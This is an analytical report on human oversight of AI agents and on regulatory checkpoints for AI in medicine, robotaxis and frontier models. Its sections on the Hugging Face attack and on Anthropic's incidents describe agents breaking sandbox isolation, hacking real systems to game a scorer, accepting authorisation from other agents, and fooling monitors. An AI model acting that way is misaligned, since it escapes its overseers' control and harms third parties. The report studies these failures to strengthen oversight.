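Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who adopted agents early. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts a job. Users review a plan once, while they have to make "dozens or hundreds" of decisions about permission prompts a day.

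Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line have written a standing rule that lets almost any command run.

People also hand over more control as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which would put experienced users on the loop instead of in it. That is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence that users would notice a dangerous action, since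 they most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or stuck (17%).

Anthropic tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

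The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own files, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the faster, less careful workers. Anthropic also published the results to justify making automatic checks the default. Even so, real users would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match the automatic check.

### How many requests one person can examine

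Suppose a user takes two minutes to approve a request carefully, which means reading the proposed action, finding out what it would affect and comparing it with what she asked for. She can examine 120 requests a day if she can concentrate on this for four hours, or 30 if she has a job of her own and can spare only an hour.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user for approval, but a second AI model reviewed them instead and rejected seven. The agent then found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to prompt the user in the other three.

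The table applies the two-minute estimate to these figures. The row on irreversible actions shows only the rough scale because it uses a different source, Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agent actions through its programming interface appeared irreversible.

| What the person has to approve | Requests per 10,000 actions | Time needed | Days at four hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 333 hours | 83 |
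| Every action outside the sandbox | 720 | 24 hours | 6 |
| Irreversible actions | 80 | 2 hours 40 minutes | Less than 1 |
| Actions on which the agent stops after an automatic refusal | 3 | 6 minutes | Less than 1 |

At 30 seconds per request, the user could answer all 720 in six hours, but she would no longer be examining them. Reducing the number of requests improves oversight far more than asking her to try harder.

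### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents damage the abilities their overseers need. (Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July.) The paper describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. It also extends Bainbridge's warning about lost practice to agents, arguing that people who leave the work to an agent lose track of what it is doing and lose the skill to judge it.

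Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and may use it to train the next model. A tired user approves confident, fluent summaries that are easy to skim. If training rewards those summaries, later models will produce more of them, and users will have even less reason to look closely.

Anthropic's experiment is good evidence of approval fatigue. The evidence for lost skills is weaker, since it comes mainly from studies of other kinds of automation and from users' own accounts. The fall in unaided detection rates at the Polish colonoscopy centres also suggests that people lose skills, but the paper cites no study that followed people overseeing agents for months and then tested them. The training loop is a hypothesis, and the paper presents it only as a possibility.

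The paper groups its remedies into six kinds. Developers would build some of them into the product, and deployers would supply the rest.

| Remedy | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The user records her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation | Anchoring on the agent's answer |
| Decision design | The agent completes a unit of work and presents all the related changes together | A stream of small requests |
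| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants known errors and checks whether review times fall while approvals stay constant | Fading attention that nobody notices |
| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the task without AI | Loss of skill |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | Fatigue |
| Role design | The approver does not benefit from the approval and has no output target | Pressure to say yes |

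Mitchell and colleagues have not tested these remedies as a package, and they acknowledge some drawbacks. Users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, and employers could use the data to judge performance. Once review time counts, reviewers can leave the window open for longer. Adding one minute of reflection to each of 720 requests would also take another 12 hours, so such friction makes sense only after decision design has cut the number of requests.

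Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for users to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan they may not have followed. They also reject the claim that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, because no interface cures the fatigue of a long session. They add that nobody has demonstrated agents so reliable that oversight is unnecessary, though some people expect developers to build them. The incidents of 2026 support this reply.

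People may not need to review routine steps if software does it better. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed. These results favour letting software decide routine steps and saving people's attention for the few actions that matter most, whereas Mitchell and colleagues would use automatic checks to supplement human review.

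### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they broke that isolation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two employees and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to investigate.

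About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that could not be completed as intended. The agents joined even though their recorded reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

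The messages and files averaged about nine a minute, day and night. Reading them all at one minute each would take a person 29 weeks of full-time work. METR had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, so the evidence on which safeguards were missing comes mainly from OpenAI. To measure the models' full abilities, the company had switched off protections it applies to customers' agents. Its automatic monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, also weren't running on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI expanded that system after the incident, so the estimate has the benefit of hindsight.

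Permission prompts would probably not have prevented the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, far too many for people to approve each step. The agents also got out through flaws in the barrier that nobody knew about, so nobody could have put a prompt there.

People had chances to intervene. An internal team saw agents using the unauthorised message board and the internet in late May. OpenAI's technical report adds that on 27 June, after a security alert, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it was not required. On 5 July, after the agents had crashed a shared service, staff took it offline. The leaders handling the response didn't understand how significant the message board was, and testing resumed two days later. The company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before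 Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A human could therefore have stopped the agents two weeks before the attack, but OpenAI lacked a clear rule for when to stop them and a reliable way to get the warning to the people in charge.

The agents also accepted permission from one another. One agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. When another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and continued. An approval therefore protects people only if it arrives through a channel that agents can't write to.

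### Tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic described a fourth case, from January. In all four, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

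Anthropic found that nobody had properly checked every route to the internet beforehand, nobody was monitoring the logs in real time, and the instructions didn't define which systems the model was allowed to attack. Of the affected organisations, the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

A human approver would have started with the same false information as the model. If she believed every target was fictional, an attack on a real company would have looked like part of the exercise. Some requests might still have made her suspicious. One model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to find money for a phone number to open an account with a public service. Anthropic thought that needing to do this much would probably have alerted a human participant. But the approver would have had to notice such requests among many hours of routine ones.

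Clearer instructions might have helped with some models, but a closed connection would have stopped both Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after it saw clues that it had no authorisation. Mythos 5 changed its behaviour little when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

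Some tests need a live internet connection, however, and these have to rely on other limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions.

### Limits on what an agent can do

Narrow permissions are the most dependable replacement for step-by-step approval. A bank's agent could read loan applications and draft letters without being able to change anyone's payment details. This limit still applies if the agent misunderstands its task or follows hidden instructions in an email, because the software gives it no way to change those details.

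Permissions tend to grow when nobody controls them. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. An automatic check caught the mismatch. Narrow permissions also reduce the number of approval prompts. OpenAI advises organisations that see too many routine requests to redraw the boundary to include common safe work before teaching the reviewer to approve them.

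The Hugging Face attack showed that a technical boundary can have flaws. OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk tests, so one flaw shouldn't be enough to let an agent out.

Human approval is most useful for actions that nobody can undo. A bank can restore a deleted draft from a backup, but it can't recall an email or easily recover a payment. If only irreversible actions needed approval, a person would have to review about 80 of every 10,000 actions by Anthropic's estimate, which is feasible in a day. Fixed rules should determine which actions need approval, because an agent trying to finish its task may describe a permanent deletion as routine cleanup. The rules also have to cover the combined effect of many small actions, since changing 50,000 customers' addresses may not be easy to reverse even though changing one is.

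Spending and rate limits cap the damage while nobody is looking. If an agent can make *r* payments an hour, each worth at most *v*, and people need *t* hours to notice a problem and stop it, the largest possible loss is

r × v × t

Suppose a bank lets an agent refund fees of up to 100, and staff need an hour to stop it. At one refund a second, a faulty agent could pay out 360,000 in that time. With a limit of 20 refunds an hour, it could pay out at most 2,000. The limit has to cover all the bank's agents together, because 1,200 agents with separate limits could pay out 2.4 million in the same hour.

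### Automatic monitoring and the power to stop

Within those limits, a second AI model can check the agent's actions and block the dangerous ones. In tests by Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's automatic reviewer refused the agent's action in 90.3% of artificial cases where the agent exceeded its instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its checker missed 17% of 52 real cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

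Anthropic's checker sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because these might lead it to make a bad decision. A monitor that also reads the agent's reasoning can detect a harmful purpose behind an innocent-looking action, but the reasoning can mislead it. When Anthropic ran one such monitor on its own incidents, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A human reader might have made the same mistake. Using both kinds of monitor gives some protection against the weaknesses of each. The UK AI Security Institute warned in December 2026 that the most capable models are becoming harder to monitor.

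Monitors also raise false alarms. Anthropic's earlier checker blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If 10 actions in 10,000 were dangerous and the checker caught 83% of them, it would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Only one in six alerts would be real, and a person who received them all might soon dismiss them as automatically as she once approved prompts. Claude Code therefore tells the agent to look for a safer way to proceed, and returns control to the user only after the checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

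Neither company claims its checker guarantees safety. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't look. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A deployer should name a person and a substitute with authority to stop the agent when a monitor raises a serious alarm, without waiting for a manager's approval. The stop control also has to be somewhere the agents can't access. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to part of the company's research infrastructure, and agents with such access might be able to disable a control there.

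OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas on 27 June the test continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. An hour is still a long time for fast agents, and OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if nobody responds.

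Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, covers how the model itself should behave. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

That last requirement addresses a main cause of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An agent that gave up on an impossible task would have had much less reason to look for a way out. OpenAI is now training its models to report broken tasks or stop safely, so the two companies have a similar goal.

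However, a model may not follow a written rule. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had recognised that they were exceeding their task. Microsoft had not yet used its draft code in training when the draft was published, and it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Until tests show that models trained on such a code stop, deployers will need limits that work even when the model doesn't comply with them.

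## What must an AI system pass before it is used on the public?

The answer depends on the product and the place. In the United States, software that reads medical scans usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before anyone can sell it. A robotaxi company in California has to obtain a series of permits. In the EU, the developer of a hiring tool will assess the tool itself, once that duty applies in December 2027. (Separate laws cover the release of the most capable general models.)

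At each of these deployment checkpoints, testers examine the system as it is that day, so the rules for later changes matter about as much as the test.

| System | Who decides | Usual evidence | What a later change requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI medical device in the US | The FDA | A comparison with a device already on sale, or a clinical trial | A new application if the change is significant, unless the FDA approved it in advance |
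| Robotaxi in California | State agencies | Test driving and the company's safety documents | Approval for major changes, such as new areas or much higher speeds |
| Hiring or credit tool in the EU | The developer | Its own checks and documentation | A new self-assessment if the change is substantial |

### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. The evidence it asks for depends on the device's risk and on whether a similar device exists.

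Most AI devices take a route called 510(k). The company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, meaning it has the same purpose and is as safe and effective. This often doesn't require a clinical trial. The company might instead run its software on stored scans and compare the answers with those of specialists. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through De Novo review, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval, normally with clinical trials.

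In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for retinal damage caused by diabetes, through its De Novo route. It was the first AI system allowed to give a screening result without a specialist interpreting the image. The company tested it on 900 people at ten primary-care sites. To pass, it had to detect more than 85% of the people with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It achieved about 87% and 90%. The company had set these pass marks before the trial, so it couldn't choose easier ones afterwards.

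That result applies to one version of the software, and developers often want to retrain theirs. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, sets out how the company will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Suppose a company wants its scan reader to work with a new make of scanner. Its plan would specify which images it will collect, how it will retrain the model, and what score the new version must reach on scans from both the old and the new machines. Under the plan, the company can release the new version without another application only if it passes. A company can't use a plan to give the device a new purpose, such as choosing a treatment.

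This suits software better than a single approval does. However, the FDA has to judge the test before the updated software exists, so one lenient pass mark could let through a series of mediocre updates.

A 2016 law excludes from FDA review certain programs that advise health professionals, provided that they don't analyse medical images and that the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. The exclusion relies on human review instead of testing, which is risky because reviewers often miss errors. Hospitals may also soon know less about such tools. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a commentary on medical AI, a federal rule will stop requiring certified health-record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how it performs, starting on 28 December.

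### Robotaxis and the Cruise suspension

US federal law doesn't require approval of self-driving software before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects afterwards. States issue permits.

For self-driving cars, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for public deployment. A separate state commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. Rules the DMV proposed in April 2025 would require at least 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before a company could apply to remove the driver, and 500,000 miles for heavy trucks.

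Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had obtained all of these permits by August 2023. On 2 October, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October, but let the company continue testing with safety drivers.

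The DMV's reasons were that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The DMV said Cruise hadn't shown it the footage of the dragging at their first meeting, but Cruise disputed this. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaved after a crash. A year later it admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

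Even a longer test might well have missed a situation as unusual as a person lying under the car after someone else's collision. Regulators therefore need truthful crash reports after release. NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. It relaxed the requirement in June 2025, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send them to hospital.

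Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a manufacturer with a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, which gives the regulator a more routine source of evidence. Emergency services can also tell companies to keep their vehicles out of an area, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to comply. Texas began requiring state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles in May 2026. The state relies largely on the company's own statement that its vehicles can obey traffic law and come to a safe stop if the system fails, but it can suspend an operator that endangers the public.

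A suspension takes cars off the road, but a recall of self-driving software usually means updating it while the cars stay in service. The update is untested until somebody checks that it works. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had complained that this continued after an earlier software fix.

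### When EU developers may assess themselves

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment. The developer must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. Article 43 sets out who carries out the assessment.

For hiring, credit, education and most of the other listed uses, the developer checks its own system, and no outsider has to review it before it goes on sale. The developer confirms that its quality-management system satisfies the Act, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and verifies that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and normally registers the system in an EU database.

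Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, face a stricter rule. Their developers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and developers who follow them are presumed to comply with the law. Otherwise, developers must use a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to carry out assessments. AI in a product that already has its own safety law generally goes through that law's procedure, so a medical device that needs an outside certificate today will still need one.

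Self-assessment is quick, and Europe may not have enough qualified assessors to examine every hiring tool. A developer that breaks the rules also risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a fine depends on somebody discovering the breach. A rejected applicant can't see bias in her own file, and a developer has an interest in finding that its own product passes. Outside checks on hiring and credit tools will mostly come after release, if an authority asks for the documents.

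The Act treats planned updates much as the FDA does. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. For a hiring tool, though, no regulator will have approved the plan.

### The Utah prescribing pilot

Utah is trying a different checkpoint, in which limited use on real patients provides the evidence for wider use. The state can adjust its rules for one AI product for a limited period, an arrangement often called a sandbox. Before signing an agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has outside experts review the proposal and tests a demonstration version for weaknesses, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*. The agency that regulates the profession must also agree.

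On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to issue new prescriptions for acne. Adults pay from $4.99 a month, answer questions about their health and upload photos of their face in different lighting. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients then check in weekly and go to a human clinician if they don't improve.

The system doesn't treat severe acne, and it can only choose from a short list of approved treatments, all applied to the skin. So however badly it misreads a photograph, it can't prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects.

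Supervision loosens in stages, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported for Becker's Hospital Review.

| Patients | What the physician does | What this can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before it goes out | A patient receiving the wrong treatment |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every prescription afterwards | A patient using the wrong treatment for long |
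| After that | Reviews a sample each week | An error continuing unnoticed across many patients |

The reviews in the second stage take place daily, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). That is probably soon enough for a cream, since using the wrong one for a day will rarely do lasting damage. The same delay would be dangerous with an overdose of insulin.

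The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla lasts twelve months, can be extended, and includes a statement that it is not an endorsement. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm. But the state can waive only its own rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asked whether the system is a medical device that needed FDA review first. The 2016 exclusion would be hard to claim, since the software analyses images and, after the first 100 patients, no professional reviews its advice before it takes effect. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in Utah's earlier programme for renewing prescriptions.

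### What 100 or 500 patients can prove

Suppose the first 100 patients pass without a serious error. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians commonly take as an upper limit the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, for small p,

p ≈ 3/n

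because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The limit is therefore 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. A system that made a serious error with three patients in every 100 would still have about a 5% chance of finishing the first stage with a perfect record. And if the error rate really were 0.6%, extending the service to 100,000 people would harm 600 of them.

(KSL's account, based on an interview with Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, has the second stage covering about 500 further patients. That would make 600 in all and lower the limit to 0.5%.)

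The calculation also assumes that the reviewing physician notices every error. If physicians notice only a share d of them, the limit rises to

3/(n·d)

In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians corrected about a third of an AI system's wrong answers. The table shows how much difference that would make. It includes 250 cases because physicians in an earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, check the first 250 prescription renewals in each drug class, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

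| Cases with no serious error found | Limit if reviewers notice every error | If they notice half | If they notice a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% |

There are reasons to expect Nolla's reviewers to miss some errors. Fadul belongs to the physician team that oversees the pilot, so the company is partly checking itself. Physicians may also have a legal reason to agree with AI. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a malpractice claim against a radiologist who had overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain. When the radiologist had worked without AI, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had pointed out the bleeding. The state could estimate d by mixing prescriptions with known errors into the files that physicians review in the second and third stages.

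Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. That is encouraging, but it isn't an error rate, because two dermatologists can reasonably prefer different creams and a clinician can agree with a mistake. If the same share held in the first stage, physicians would disagree with up to about four of the 100 prescriptions, and it would matter most whether any of those four were dangerous. The state should count every dangerous recommendation that a physician corrected, even though it harmed no patient, because in the second stage it would have gone straight to the pharmacy.

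One serious error considerably weakens the evidence that the system is safe, though it doesn't prove that the system is unsafe. The upper limit on the rate of serious errors rises from about 3/n to 4.7/n, which is almost 1% after 500 patients. Utah should decide in advance how many errors would stop the expansion, as the retinal trial did with its pass marks, because a company with paying customers has an incentive to treat the first error as an exception.

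The weekly samples can show whether the error rate is rising, but they protect few patients. If Nolla eventually served 1,000 new patients a week, physicians checked 100 of them, and 0.5% of prescriptions were seriously wrong, five patients a week would receive a bad prescription. In about 60% of weeks, the sample would include none of those five.

By the same arithmetic, test driving can prove little about the risk of death. US crashes kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its robotaxis' death rate is below one per 100 million miles, a company would have to drive them 300 million miles without a death. In 50,000 miles, it can find only common faults.

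### Updates and new patients

The 3/n limit applies to one version of a system, used on one kind of patient. If Nolla changed its model after the 100th patient, only the next 400 cases would test the new version, so a clean record at the 500th would support a limit of 0.75%, not 0.6%. If Nolla changed the model every month, it might never collect enough cases to support a useful limit for any version.

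After a small update, a company can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and have physicians review only the cases where the recommendations differ. Repeating all the testing each time would be excessive. Fadul told KSL that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If an update changed the recommendation in 2% of 10,000 cases, physicians would have 200 to review. The comparison would reveal most errors the update introduced by accident, but not how it handles photographs unlike the stored ones. The Utah agreement requires every party to sign any change to Nolla's proposal, so whether a model update needs the state's consent depends on how precisely the proposal describes the software.

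New groups of patients cause a similar problem. Fadul hopes to offer the service from the age of 13, but the pilot admits only adults, so it will produce no direct evidence about teenagers, whose skin and medical histories differ. The pilot may also include too few patients from some groups. For example, inflammation often looks different in photographs of dark skin. If 50 of the first 500 patients have dark skin and the system makes no errors on them, its error rate for that group could still be as high as 6%, which the overall upper limit of 0.6% would hide.

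Cases may also not be independent. If most of the early patients live in one city, heard about the app from the same advertisement and own recent phones, the state learns less from 500 of them than it would from 500 people drawn from all over Utah.

### Whether checkpoints are worth the delay

Checkpoints cost money and delay useful systems, and people can suffer during the delay. Waymo calculated that across 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, but it covers a large number of miles. If it is even roughly right, each year that a city keeps such cars out, some people suffer injuries they would otherwise have avoided. In medicine, Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, pointed to long waits, high prices and a shortage of workers.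 For a patient who can't get a dermatologist's appointment, the alternative to Nolla is no treatment at all.

Tests can also be a poor guide to how a system performs in real use. In 2020, Google researchers reported on a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that had performed at specialist level on stored images. When nurses in Thai clinics used it, it rejected about a fifth of their photographs as too poor to grade, partly because the rooms were badly lit. A week's trial in one clinic would have revealed this problem, unlike further laboratory testing on good photographs.

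These are good objections to long testing under artificial conditions, and staged release answers them in large part. It lets some patients benefit immediately, and it uses photographs from their own bathrooms. *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) presents the idea through Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. Anderson considers the lack of proof that medical AI tools work a bigger obstacle than policy. Utah has also signed contracts with two large hospital systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

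Staged release still uses members of the public to find faults, which is easier to defend for some products than for others. Nolla's patients chose to sign up, and most errors with a cream are reversible, but the pedestrian in San Francisco had not agreed to take part. A company should have to show more evidence of safety before the first stage when strangers bear the risk or a single failure can kill.

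Someone with no stake in a pilot should also evaluate the evidence from it. Boyd told KSL that companies send monthly reports, including how many patients they have served and what outcomes they have observed. The companies therefore do much of the observing themselves. The agreement allows the state to bring in outside auditors and share de-identified patient data with them, which would help if the auditors re-examine a random sample of prescriptions themselves.

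The authorities disagreed about the evidence from the Doctronic pilot. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter strongly recommending that the pilot be suspended, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. The law firm adds that the incidents reported so far ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". The board had learned of the agreement late, and some of its members took part in planning the Nolla pilot. A published limit on errors would have given both sides a standard for judging those incidents.

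Utah is now deciding what should follow its pilots. Under a draft law that the AI office posted on 24 November, checking only a sample of outputs, or checking them after they reach the patient, would not count as meaningful review. Nonalgorithmic explains that a system without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary sandbox agreement, and that whoever controls it could be sued for malpractice like a doctor. Under the draft, Nolla's system has meaningful review only for its first 100 patients. Even if it made no errors with the next 400, it could not leave the sandbox unless the legislature changed the draft or Nolla went back to having a clinician approve each prescription.

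## What must developers of the most capable models do before and after release?

Utah could design a test for Nolla's system because it has one job, choosing an acne treatment from a short list. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, and the same one may draft a contract, look for flaws in a bank's software and advise someone about chest pain. A regulator who wanted to approve each use separately would have to set thousands of pass marks, including some for uses that customers invent after the release.

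Rules for a particular use still apply to whoever builds a product on the model. If an employer uses a frontier model to rank job applicants in Colorado, the state's hiring rules cover the ranking. But some dangers, such as an ability to help make a biological weapon, are present in the model whatever it is used for, and the auditor of a hiring tool has no reason to look for them.

Checking a model for the first time at release can also be too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in OpenAI's own tests. Rules for frontier models therefore have to cover a company's internal use of a model as well as the sale of access to it.

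### How a safety framework works

Developers rely mainly on safety frameworks, documents in which a company commits to specific precautions if its models become capable of certain kinds of harm.

The company first sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would be dangerous without extra protection. The threshold might be the ability to substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company then tests for that ability. It could give one group of volunteers the model and another only the internet, ask both to plan a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, and have experts grade the plans.

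If the group with the model does much better, the framework requires safeguards. These might include filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters. Senior staff then decide whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model.

It is easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it lacks one. Testers may not find the instructions or tools that produce the model's best work, so their result is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what it can do. Scores also vary by chance. Suppose the threshold is solving half of all hacking tasks, and a model solves 45 out of 100. Its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 55%. To be reasonably sure that any model without the safeguards has a true rate below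 half, the company would have to apply them to every model that scores above about 40.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons.

### What the laws require

Frameworks began as voluntary promises. California's *SB 53* (2025), which followed an expert report commissioned by the governor, made them compulsory for the largest developers from January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copied much of SB 53's text.

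All three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

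The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, explains how. Developers who sign the Code can rely on it to show compliance, while others must do so another way.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
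|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
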